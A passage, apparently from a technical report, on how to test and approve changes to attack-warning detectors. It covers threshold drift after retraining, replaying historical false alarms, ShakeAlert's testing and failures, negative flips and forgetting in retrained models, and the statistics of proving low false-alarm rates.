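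Someone also has to be responsible for the settings. When the FAA reviewed its altitude alarms after the Guam crash, its staff gave different answers about who had authority to adjust them. The review also found three facilities where staff had entered heights above the ground into software that required heights above sea level. At two of them, the alarms were set hundreds of feet too low. Even if someone had approved the exact number entered, the alarm would still have sounded too late.

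### How retraining moves the threshold

A learned detector can develop the same fault without anyone changing the threshold. Suppose the sensor in the example feeds a learned detector with a threshold of 5, and a retrained version scores both harmless events and missiles half a point higher. False alarms rise from 0.3 to 3.4 a year and misses fall from 16 to 6.7 percent, just as if someone had lowered the old threshold to 4.5. An auditor who compared the setting with the baseline would find no change, because the threshold is still 5.

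The mix of training examples can cause such a shift. Some detectors give their score as a probability, which depends on how common launches were in the training data. If half the examples were launches, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. If engineers retrain the detector on a year of ordinary satellite data, with one launch for every 39 other events, the same score corresponds to a ratio of 156. If they leave the threshold at 0.80, the detector needs evidence 39 times as strong to raise an alarm and will miss more launches.

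The approved record should therefore contain the permitted error rates, with the threshold listed as the setting that achieves them for one version. Engineers would recalculate the threshold after each retraining. In the first case, they would raise it to 5.5 and recover the old rates exactly. If retraining has moved the scores of fires closer to those of missiles, no threshold will recover both rates, and the engineers will have to either ask the leaders which error rate they would rather let rise or keep the old version.

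## Testing a change against past false alarms and odd events

Engineers set a threshold using error rates averaged over mostly ordinary recordings. One odd event, such as the Moon rising in front of a radar, barely changes the average, but such events have caused several of the best-known false alarms. To find out how a new version handles them, engineers have to run it on recordings of those events, which also requires playback equipment.

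Programmers of the SAGE air defense network had a replay tool named ROSE (Replay for Over-all System Evaluation). It repeated identical test conditions, so if a fault disappeared after a correction, they could attribute this to the correction rather than to a change in air traffic. The SAGE Programming Agency also listed what anyone reporting a fault should write down: the program version, the time and frame number, which of the two computers was running, whether the data were live or simulated, the track numbers, and whether an operator had taken the "Record Track Action". The last item suggests that some recordings were made only if someone thought to make them. An attack-warning center should record continuously, because a false alarm can be over before anyone thinks to start recording.

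### What to store and how to compare versions

An anomaly library is a set of recordings or reconstructions of past events that fooled or nearly fooled a warning system. It supplies the hard cases for regression tests, which Directive 3000.09 requires for altered weapon systems but not for warning systems.

Each entry should start with raw data, taken as close to the sensor as storage allows. An alarm log can't replace them, because it contains only the old version's conclusions, such as "one missile, off Oregon", which a new version can't process. Engineers should also keep the settings and reference tables in force on the day of the event, and the time each piece of data reached the computer, since late or garbled data can cause a fault by themselves.

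The library also needs events that the old version judged correctly, especially those it nearly got wrong. If it holds only events that the old version misjudged, any change will look harmless or beneficial, because the set can't contain negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

Each entry in the test set needs a label backed by evidence, just as training data does, and the old system's output is not enough evidence. For example, an automatic summary by ShakeAlert (2025), the US earthquake warning system, lists a magnitude 5.9 earthquake east of Carson City, Nevada, that never happened.

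Engineers should first check that the old version reproduces its original result on the test computer. They should then run the new version on the same recording and compare the two versions at each stage, from the objects detected, through the scores and projected landing areas, to the time of the alarm.

Every difference between the old and new versions' scores needs an explanation, even an apparent improvement. Suppose the old version gave a falling rocket body a score of 0.85, above its alarm threshold of 0.80, and the new version gives it 0.60. The new version may be better at telling falling objects from rising ones, or a programmer may have made it ignore short tracks low over the ocean, where a submarine's missile would also first appear. Engineers can test which explanation is right by replaying a submarine test launch to see whether its score has dropped too. If another harmless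 event rises from 0.30 to 0.78, neither version raises an alarm, but the new score is just below the threshold and engineers should find out why.

### Five events worth storing

Some false alarms involved real missiles or rockets, so a single label of "attack" or "no attack" is not enough. Each case in the library needs separate labels for what the sensor should have detected and what the officers should have concluded.

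| Event | What was really there | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, October 1960 | The Moon | No object within missile range |
| Mount Hebo radar, October 1979 | A rocket body about to fall out of orbit | An object, but no launch |
| Kuril Islands, March 1980 | Soviet missiles on a training flight | A launch, landing in Kamchatka |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | No launch |
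| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A research rocket | A launch, but no attack on Russia |

No public evidence shows that raw sensor data survive from any of the five events. Engineers without access to secret archives would have to reconstruct the data, which is much easier for some events than for others.

The 1960 alarm came from a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radar that picked up "echoes from the moon", as the National Security Archive recounts. A radar calculates distance from the delay between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If other pulses have gone out before the echo returns, a simple processor may match it to the wrong one. Suppose the pulses are spaced so that an echo from 3,000 miles away returns just as the next pulse leaves. The Moon is about 239,000 miles away, so its echo arrives 79 pulses late and appears to come from an object 2,000 miles away. By later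 accounts, engineers changed the processing to reject lunar echoes. Replaying recorded lunar echoes tests whether a new receiver or program still rejects them. These recordings are also easier to replace than those of other past events, because any radar that can detect the Moon can make a new one.

The October 1979 event can be used to test whether a radar can tell a falling object from a rising one after tracking it for only a short time. At four in the morning on October 3, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, the national security adviser's military assistant, to report a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later said the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The GAO attributes the alarm to the radar at Mount Hebo, in Oregon, which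 reported a launch and an impact when it detected a low rocket body. NORAD kept the catalog of objects in orbit and predicted when they would fall, so a useful reconstruction would include the catalog as it stood that night, to test whether the warning software consults it in time. The Pave Paws radar in California later replaced Mount Hebo, though the GAO doesn't present this as a cure for the fault.

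One page later, the GAO instead blames Mount Hebo for the March 1980 alarm, but that date is almost certainly wrong. Declassified memos indicate that the Mount Hebo alarm was in October, when Odom's call concerned a launch off the coast where the radar stood. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), his memo on the March event, describes real launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and doesn't mention Mount Hebo. The radar was also too far away to have detected those missiles. They landed in Kamchatka, more than 3,000 miles from Oregon, and at that distance the Earth's curvature would have hidden anything less than about 1,800 miles up.

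Early in a missile's flight, computers can only project a "fan" of places where it might land. For one of the Kuril missiles, the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon and NORAD convened a threat assessment conference at 9:32 p.m. on March 14, Washington time, and the president's airborne command post began to taxi. The conference ended five minutes later, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. Odom thought the conference might have been avoidable but was prudent. The correct output therefore changes with time, and the label has to record what was reasonable after one minute and after five. Odom counted two missiles and the GAO counted four, so a careful entry would include both figures until someone could check them against sensor data.

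This event can be used to test how a new version projects landing areas. A version that narrows the fan sooner is an improvement only if the true landing point stays inside it. No specific correction seems to have followed the event. The GAO described repairs for the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms, but it expected false launch indications like these to recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

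On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds into the satellite's sensor. The Soviet Union later added satellites in a different orbit, which gave a second view of the same missile fields, and some accounts also mention changes to the software. As a test case, the event covers a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. Engineers can calculate when that alignment will recur for their own satellites and record real clouds at those times, but they can't recreate the Soviet sensor's readings without its design.

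The Norwegian rocket of January 25, 1995 carried instruments to study the northern lights. A Russian radar detected it, its path resembled that of a missile from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. How close this came to a dangerous decision is disputed. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice hadn't reached the radar's operators. Governments later revised the way they pass on such notices. Engineers could reconstruct the event from the flight path, which the scientists who launched the rocket knew, and should replay it both with and without the notice. The system should match the launch to the announcement when it has the notice. If the notice is missing, calling a conference may be the right response, and engineers should be suspicious of a version that raises no alert.

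### How ShakeAlert tests its software

The best documented civil counterpart is ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs in California, Oregon and Washington. It detects an earthquake near its source and sends alerts to phones and machines before strong shaking reaches them. Both ShakeAlert and attack-warning systems must work within seconds or minutes, and the events that matter most to them are rare.

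*Earthquake Early Warning ShakeAlert System*, by Cochran, Kohler and colleagues, describes ShakeAlert's test platform as it stood in 2018. Testing is independent of the software's developers. A candidate version runs for at least two weeks on live data, on servers that match the production system. It also processes recordings of more than 120 past events, fed in one second at a time to simulate live data. Besides earthquakes, these include sensor calibrations, noisy and dead channels, leap-second corrections, software restarts and distant earthquakes, some of which had caused false alerts.

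Repeating a test exactly is harder with ShakeAlert than it was with SAGE, because ShakeAlert processes many stations in parallel. Small differences in the order of processing change the results, usually by less than 5 percent, and sometimes change the number of alerts. The testers therefore run four to eight copies at once and average the results. For an attack-warning system, the average alone would be unsafe because it could hide a false attack that appeared in one run out of eight, so a change board should also see the worst run.

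Each alert gets a score that combines accuracy and speed:

score = 2/3 × (M + E + O)/3 + 1/3 × T

M falls steadily from 100 percent when the magnitude is correct to zero when it is off by 2.0. E falls in the same way with error in the location, reaching zero at 100 kilometers, and O with error in the starting time, reaching zero at 15 seconds. T measures how promptly the alert came. An alert that is off by 0.5 in magnitude, 10 kilometers in location and 1.5 seconds in starting time gets 75 percent for M and 90 percent each for E and O. If T is 80 percent, the score is about 83.

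One overall measure averages these scores, counts each missed earthquake as zero and subtracts one percentage point for each false alert. It therefore implicitly weighs misses against false alerts. In a set of 40 earthquakes, missing one that would have scored 83 lowers the average by about two points, as much as two false alerts. In a set of 120, the same miss lowers the average by only 0.7 points, less than one false alert. Testers could change the relative weight of a miss by adding earthquake recordings to the library.

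In the test that Cochran and colleagues report, the software matched 28 of 40 main earthquakes, issued accurate but late alerts for 4 and missed 8. They give no passing score. The results go into a report that supports a recommendation on whether to install the version. In 2026 the general rule was still to compare a new version with the installed one. Smith, Graves and McGuire (2026), in *Earthquake Early Warning Testing*, write that a change should improve warning time or accuracy while adding as little complexity as possible. This comparison makes sense when no version is perfect, but it would let a serious weakness continue indefinitely if both versions share it.

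### Two failures after testing

Two earthquakes near Ridgecrest, California, in July 2019, of magnitude 6.4 and 7.1, exposed a weakness in the ShakeAlert earthquake warning software. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the larger one, only 25 to 30 percent of the recorded sites with strong shaking could have had a usable warning. Sites with even stronger shaking could have had none. Some data arrived late, but the software would have failed anyway because it relied too heavily on an algorithm that used only the first four or five seconds of data from each station. As a result, its magnitude estimate could never have reached 7.1.

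Replay had not exposed this, for reasons that an attack-warning center should recognize. The large earthquakes in the test set dated from before the network's expansion, when there were far fewer stations. The scoring mostly rewarded agreement with the official catalog for small and moderate earthquakes. The main score in 2018 also used only the first estimate for each event, so it did not penalize a magnitude that then failed to grow. Years of refinement against these tests achieved very low false-alert rates, which helped ShakeAlert gain the public's trust, but did not prepare the system for the large earthquakes that it mainly exists to warn about.

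USGS and its partners then greatly enlarged the test set. They added a measure that rewards long warnings where shaking is strong and another that penalizes alerts sent over too wide an area. The results improved, and in the magnitude 6.4 earthquake near Ferndale, California, in 2022, places with severe shaking got up to 12 seconds' warning.

One of the repairs gave more weight to the stations with the longest recordings, so that magnitude estimates would grow faster in a large earthquake. Replays in the new tests showed that this also made the highest estimates too high on average. The engineers kept the change but added a pause that confines alerts to within 100 kilometers of the earthquake for the first five seconds. In 2023 the system first estimated an earthquake at Prattville, California, at magnitude 6.4, then lowered the estimate to 5.5 within those five seconds. McGuire and colleagues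 report that the pause kept an unnecessary alert from reaching phones in Sacramento.

By August 2024 the live record in California was good. Marty, in *CEEWS*, counts 106 correct alerts, 8 missed earthquakes and 3 false alerts since October 2019. All three false alerts were for real earthquakes that the system had located badly.

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert sent phones an alert for a nonexistent earthquake near Carson City. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation. Five stations near the California–Nevada border had produced false readings. A communications fault affected three, the fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth picked up city noise. Safeguards against such signals existed but "proved insufficient".

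ShakeAlert's initial detection normally requires at least four stations, but here a single communications fault accounted for three of them. The 2018 test set contained noisy channels and restarts, so its designers had foreseen bad signals. But the platform did not at the time reproduce late data or lost stations, and communications trouble contributed to both the Ridgecrest and the Nevada failures. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) lists the handling of spurious triggers among the issues raised by an earlier event, a real magnitude 7.0 earthquake off California in December 2024.

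On January 13, 2026, USGS was still investigating. It planned to change how the software recognizes and processes false triggers without slowing real alerts, but it didn't say which changes it would make or when.

### What replay cannot settle

An attack-warning library would have the same gaps and fewer events to fill them. The five historical alarms had five different causes, and a version that handles all of them could fail on an alarm with a sixth cause. Failing a replay is therefore much stronger evidence against a version than passing one is in its favor. If a new version mistakes the Moon for a missile, the board can reject it however well it performs on average.

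Old recordings also come from old sensors. *Improving Detections by Reducing Problematic Triggers* makes this point about ShakeAlert, whose historical recordings come mostly from older, foreign or out-of-network earthquakes and therefore from a different set of stations. Engineers can blur a sharp image to imitate an older satellite, but they can't recover detail that the older satellite never recorded. Any surviving data from Mount Hebo would need conversion before a modern radar's software could use them, and a mistake in the conversion could create or remove the feature that caused the alarm. Odd events recorded by the current sensors are worth more, so the library should include every new event that puzzles the duty officers.

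The usual way to keep developers from tuning a change to the test cases is to withhold some cases from them. This works only if they can't keep trying. Suppose a worthless change has an even chance of getting each of three withheld events right, or one chance in eight of passing all three. If the developers submit ten such changes, the chance that at least one passes is about 74 percent. An independent group should hold these cases, limit the number of attempts and replace cases whose results have become known. The drawback is that developers can't learn from the withheld events. ShakeAlert instead made its test data open so that outsiders could use it and check the results. Most attack-warning data is too secret for that, but a government could still give the withheld set to a second team with clearance.

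Engineers can expand a small library of test events by altering recordings of real ones. *Testing the ShakeAlert earthquake early warning system using synthesized earthquake sequences* combines the signals of two well-recorded earthquakes, shifting one by anything from 60 seconds earlier to 180 seconds later. This uses real ground motion to simulate overlapping earthquakes that nobody has recorded. For the Nevada alert, engineers could replay each of the 31 possible combinations of the five bad signals to find the smallest number that causes an alarm. They could turn the track of a Kuril missile toward Oregon one degree at a time to see when the system starts to classify it as a threat. They could also add the heat of a recorded test launch to an image of sunlit clouds to check whether a filter that rejects the clouds now hides the missile too.

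Copies of an event share the same sensor and background, so even a thousand of them count as only one event. If some copies go into a learned detector's training data and others into the withheld set, the detector may pass because it has already been fitted to that background. All copies of an event should therefore go into the same set.

Testers have no recording of a nuclear attack to replay. Seismologists have a similar but milder problem, because large earthquakes are rare on the US West Coast. Smith and colleagues explain that ShakeAlert's testers therefore use recordings from Japan and are adding simulated earthquakes on the San Andreas and other dangerous faults. For missiles, the nearest substitute is a test flight. It provides real heat and a real track, but usually of only one missile or a few, on a familiar range and in peacetime, so testers have to simulate a mass attack.

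If the simulation and the detector rely on the same assumptions about how a missile burns or how an enemy would time the launches, a good result shows only that the two programs are consistent. Engineers can partly test these assumptions by simulating a flight they have also recorded and comparing the simulated and recorded raw sensor readings. The November 1979 simulation looked convincing on NORAD's screens, but its details might not have matched what a satellite records. Even a close match for one missile doesn't show how hundreds of plumes, decoys and nuclear explosions would look together. Engineers can only estimate that from physics and guesses about the enemy's plans.

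## What retraining can break in a learned detector

Engineers usually retrain a detector to fix a known weakness, such as a new missile that it misses. The new version often fixes the weakness and makes fewer errors overall. But it can fail on events that the old version handled well, because ordinary training reduces only the average error.

### Fewer errors, but new ones

Suppose engineers run both versions of a detector on the same 10,000 recorded events.

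| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 400 | 100 |

A retrained detector might make 300 errors on 10,000 test cases where the old version made 500. If it repairs 400 of the old errors, repeats 100 and makes 200 new ones, the new errors are negative flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent. An update that repaired 200 errors and made no new ones would have the same accuracy but no negative flips, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish the two updates.

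*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard measures of this problem. One compares the number of flips with the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In the example, the new version's 3 percent error rate, applied to the 9,500 events the old version got right, would give 285 flips, so 200 is only modestly better than chance.

The experiments used ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled photographs. They compared two networks of the same design that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both were right 78.3 percent of the time, but they differed on 10.4 percent of the test photographs. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about 5 percent of the answers from right to wrong without improving accuracy.

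Later work found the same pattern in search systems and language models. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the individual searches that get worse when a new search component replaces an old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for an easily computed warning sign, such as low confidence or a large shift in output, that would predict which cases a language model would start getting wrong after an update. It found none that worked everywhere, so engineers still have to replay past events to find those cases.

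### Luck in the training run

Retraining involves random choices, and the usual tests may not reveal their effects. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random seed (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). On ordinary photographs, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent and varied by about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7 percent and varied by 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated copies.

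Retraining can change how a detector handles unusual events even if nobody has changed the data. Machine learning researchers call the cause underspecification. Many different sets of weights fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and chance determines which of them training produces. An attack-warning detector could therefore handle the rising Moon correctly in one version and wrongly in the next. Engineers can find out how much the detector's behavior depends on chance by training several candidates with different random seeds and comparing them on unusual events.

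### Forgetting

When engineers continue training a network on new data alone, it can lose abilities that the new data don't exercise. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The closest public parallel to infrared warning is *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), in which Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag trained a drone detector on three collections of thermal video in turn. After each stage, they tested it on the first collection and gave it a score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of drones it found with the share of its detections that were right.

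| Drones in the first collection | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.060 |
| Normal | 0.719 | 0.684 | 0.079 |
| Large | 0.461 | 0.494 | 0.000 |
| All sizes | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.068 |

The third collection consisted almost entirely of tiny and small drones and had no large ones. After retraining on it, the detector lost nearly all its earlier ability and scored only 0.083 on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that large drones suffered most because nothing in the new data rewarded the network for detecting them. This can't fully explain the losses, because the score for small drones also fell by about nine-tenths, even though they made up 12 percent of the new data. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of drone size, because the second stage included a safeguard against forgetting and the third did not.

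The trained weights changed less in the third stage than in the second, yet the total loss was about 18 times as large. A change board therefore can't judge the risk of a retraining by how much the weights file has changed.

Forgetting is also uneven across categories when engineers try to prevent it. *STAR-IOD* (2026) describes a detector for satellite and aerial images that learns new categories in steps. It kept high scores on planes and ships, but its scores fell by 19.1 points on harbors and 11.5 on bridges, which it had detected poorly from the start. Missile types with few recordings may be similarly vulnerable. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) reports better retention with another method, but its detector still missed small objects and objects that blended into clutter, which are hard for any detector.

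Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-Stage Incremental Object Detector*, examined the parts of one common type of detector and found that forgetting occurred mainly in the part that classifies objects. The part that locates them held up well. A warning detector of that type might still locate a hot spot but mislabel it as a fire, so testers should check the location and the label separately.

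Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) studied malicious phone apps in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*. Like attacks, these apps are rare and change to escape detection. When the researchers updated a detector on new data alone, an average of 3.2 percent of the malware went from detected to missed, while only 0.5 percent of harmless apps went from accepted to flagged. Malware made up a tenth of one of their datasets, so overall accuracy there would mostly reflect the harmless apps.

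### New sensors and shifted scores

If retraining shifts every score by the same amount, engineers can correct for it by recalculating the threshold. A new sensor can make the shift uneven. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random choices. For two of the versions, they compared how often disease was actually present at each score. The results matched closely for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly for a fifth type that was not in it.

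A threshold set with recordings from old satellites could therefore suit one version of the detector but be wrong for another once a new satellite's data arrive. Engineers need labeled recordings from every type of sensor in use, and perhaps a separate threshold for each type. Until a new satellite has supplied enough recordings, the detector's scores on its data deserve less trust than the same scores on data from an old one.

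### Labels that repeat the detector's mistakes

If a detector misses 10 of 200 launches and analysts review only the events that raised an alarm, the 10 missed launches enter the archive labeled as harmless. The next version then learns from those examples to classify such launches as harmless.

The same labels also make the test unreliable. If a better version detects those ten launches, the test counts ten negative flips, because by the archive's labels the old version was right to raise no alarm. A board that tried to prevent negative flips would then be preserving the old version's mistakes.

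Ghiani and colleagues used labels with a related weakness. They counted an app as malware if at least four virus scanners flagged it, or ten in one dataset, and as harmless if none did, so malware that every scanner missed would count as harmless. They discarded apps with only a few flags, which probably made the test easier than real use.

Nobody knows how quickly such errors would build up in a warning detector. Analysts can limit them by also checking a random sample of events that raised no alarm against evidence from another sensor.

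### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct remedy is to make new errors more costly during training. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's answers are. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, add a second term:

total loss = L + λD

L is the ordinary loss and D is the loss on the examples that the old version got right. With λ set to 1, errors on those examples count twice. On three small prediction problems, the extra weight let developers trade some accuracy for fewer new errors. Yan and colleagues found that similar weighting barely helped on ImageNet. On another photograph collection, they found that it raised negative flips from 7.8 to 11.1 percent.

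They had more success with distillation, which trains the new version to imitate the old one's scores. Engineers freeze the old version, run it on every training example, and penalize the new version for departing from its scores. Ordinary distillation also passes on the old mistakes. Focal distillation, their refinement, gives more weight to examples that the old version got right. Simplified to a single score, the penalty is

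(α + βc) × ½(new score − old score)²

where c is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, their usual setting, a change in score from 4 to 2 costs 12 if the old version was right and only 2 if it was wrong.

| Method on ImageNet | Negative flips | New version's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 6.44% | 30.29% |
| Extra weight on examples the old version got right | 5.72% | 29.34% |
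| Ordinary distillation | 3.90% | 31.12% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% |
| Averaging 16 networks | 1.70% | 25.98% |

Focal distillation removed almost two-thirds of the flips for a small loss of accuracy, but raising β to 20 increased flips to 6.94 percent. The method was also much less effective when the new version had to learn additional categories, which is closer to adding a missile type. When the number of categories rose from 500 to 1,000, it cut flips from 8.05 to 7.07 percent at best.

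Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that adding new categories reduces the margin by which the correct category wins, so a slight change in the model can change its answer. During training they add a bonus to the scores of new categories, which forces the network to separate the old ones more clearly, and they remove the bonus afterwards. To preserve accuracy on the new categories, they also train the network to imitate a second model trained from scratch on all the data. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.15 to 6.09 percent with almost no change in overall error, but the method requires training an extra model.

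Reducing the number of detections lost in retraining can lower the overall detection rate. When Ghiani and colleagues added focal distillation to simple updating, the share of malware that the detector stopped catching after an update fell from 2.9 to 1.8 percent on their larger dataset. But the detector then caught 81 percent of all malware instead of 85 percent. An attack-warning center might reasonably reject that trade-off.

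Averaging 16 networks reduced both kinds of error, but it takes about 16 times the computing, and the old version must also be a group of networks. Running the old version alongside the new one is an alternative that takes less computing. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that choose between the two versions' answers, or merge them, case by case.

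The simplest way to combine the two versions is to raise an alarm if either one does. If every error in the example of 10,000 events were a missed launch, this rule would miss only the 100 launches that both versions miss. If every error were a false alarm, it would produce all 700 false alarms that either version produces.

Engineers can also cap the negative flip rate, with separate limits for important event types, as they can for other error rates. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, describe a Fujitsu project with such a requirement. They updated a model that classified car images for security uses, and changed the training objective to suppress regressions in one specified class.

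A more direct remedy for forgetting is to keep old examples in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues stored 300 images from their first collection, 75 for each of four drone sizes, and mixed one stored image into training for every four new ones. The score on the first collection after stage 3 rose from 0.07 to 0.36. Choosing the 75 at random gave 0.45, at least as good as choosing the most typical ones. The researchers credit the balance of sizes, but they didn't test an unbalanced set, and each result comes from a single training run.

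An attack-warning center may not need to retrain on new data alone. Malware researchers do so because about 450,000 new samples appear every day. US warning satellites recorded about 8,000 infrared events a year by Borja's account, so engineers could probably retrain on the whole archive each time. In the malware tests, training on all the old data as well as the new cut the losses from 3.2 to 1.2 percent. Full retraining takes longer than a quick update, and rare launches may still need extra weight. Engineers also still need the withheld test cases, because some losses remain.

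### What crews have to relearn

People who work with a detector learn where it fails. Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when an update makes that knowledge wrong. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept its answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or have the correct answer computed and neither gain nor lose money. The assistant was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which kinds of objects it misjudged, such as blue squares.

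After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85 percent. When the update only removed errors, leaving those on small blue squares, players earned more. When it also introduced errors on objects that players had learned to trust, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate assistant. The penalty contributed, since one wrong acceptance canceled four right ones. Performance recovered as players learned the new pattern.

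Later studies suggest that people need help to notice such changes. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had people use one of two face-recognition models to match historical photographs, without telling them which model it was or whether it had changed. Participants had trouble noticing the switch, although it affected their behavior and performance. In a companion study, ten regular users who could compare the models developed conflicting theories about them.

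In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a software agent in a simple grid game and then judged whether its updated version was better. They tended to assume it was, even though the instructions said that updates could do harm. They judged better after watching the old and new versions side by side in a situation where the two versions' results differed most. Having helped to train the agent may have made them more optimistic than a crew would be.

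No public study has tested attack-warning crews after a detector update, so applying these results to them is an inference. Crews are trained professionals who can compare several sensors, which should help. But Bansal's players learned the right answer after every round, while a crew may wait months for another example of the same error. If an update creates an error on a type of event that occurs 12 times a year, and five crews share the shifts equally, each crew will see that type of event two or three times a year on average.

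Crews would therefore have to relearn mostly in training. Before an update goes live, engineers could show crews replays of the events on which the old and new versions differ most, give the correct answers, and say how common each type of event is so that a dramatic example doesn't distort the crews' expectations. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes tailoring updates to each user instead. That might suit a doctor's AI assistant, but command posts that have to confer about the same attack need the same version.

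Crews must relearn a detector's errors after retraining, which is also a reason to retrain less often and sometimes to prefer the less accurate candidate. Suppose one candidate makes 350 errors, all of which the old version also made, and another makes 300, of which 200 are new. If the errors are false alarms, a crew that already recognizes the 350 may do better with the first candidate. If they are missed launches, familiarity helps much less, because the crew gets no alarm to question.

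## How much evidence a change needs

The change board has to decide whether the engineers' preferred version has enough test evidence behind it. A report of "no false alarms in testing" can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how long the test ran and how closely it resembled real operation. An approver can work out most of the report's strength on paper.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system gives false attack warnings at a constant average rate of λ a year, each unrelated to the last. The chance that it gives none in T years is e^(−λT), which drops to 5 percent when λT reaches about 3. If a test runs for T years without a false warning, statisticians call 3/T the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, because any higher rate would have produced that result less than 5 percent of the time.

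If a test runs for T years without a false warning, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-warning rate is about 3/T per year. To support a claim of fewer than one false warning a century, that bound has to be no higher than 0.01, so the test has to run for at least 300 years. If one false warning occurs during the test, the required length rises to more than 450 years.

| Claim, at 95 percent confidence | Test time with no false warning | Test time with one false warning |
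|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one a month | 3 months | 4.7 months |
| Fewer than one a year | 3 years | 4.7 years |
| Fewer than one a decade | 30 years | 47 years |
| Fewer than one a century | 300 years | 474 years |

Short trials therefore rule out only very bad versions. If a warning center tested a version on live data for two weeks, ShakeAlert's minimum, and saw no false alarms, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would still be 78 a year.

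According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a program that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running as long again without failing, if the observer had no prior knowledge of it. After one failure-free year, the chance of ten more is 1 in 11.

The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. If an old version has run for 20 years without a false warning and a new one for one year, their bounds are 0.15 and 3 false warnings a year. A board that used those bounds to compare the versions would treat the new one as 20 times worse, although neither has given a false warning. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions.

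The rule also assumes a constant rate of alarms. NORAD's alarms of June 3 and June 6, 1980, came from the same fault, and such a fault can take a system from no alarms in a year to two in a week.

### When replay and extra copies count

Nobody can test for 300 years, so engineers look for faster ways to accumulate operating time. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets strict conditions for counting past operation as evidence. The past inputs must follow the same distribution as those in future use, and the record keepers must have noticed every failure.

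Replay meets the second condition easily for false attack warnings. No archive contains a nuclear attack, so any attack warning during a replay is false. The first condition is harder. Twenty years of complete recordings can count as up to 20 years, which would give a bound of about one false warning every seven years. Playing them 15 times doesn't count as 300 years, because the detector processes the same events each time. The recordings count for much less if engineers trained or tuned the new version on them, or if they come from sensors no longer in use. A selected set of odd events, such as an anomaly library, doesn't represent any particular length of time.

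Replay also bypasses some of the live equipment. Playing back the sensor data from June 1980 on a test computer would not have reproduced the alarms, because the suspected chip was in the live communications equipment. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a similar case, in which a developer had assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

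Running extra copies adds evidence when each copy receives its own inputs. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, accumulates 300 years of flying time in less than a year. But 300 copies of a warning program connected to the same satellite all receive the same data, so running them for a year gives only one year of evidence about how the program handles clouds. It does give 300 years of evidence about random chip failures if each copy runs on its own hardware.

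Even separate nights may resemble each other too closely to count as independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops cautious bounds for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Faster computers make long simulated tests practical, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the result then depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy.

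### Missed attacks

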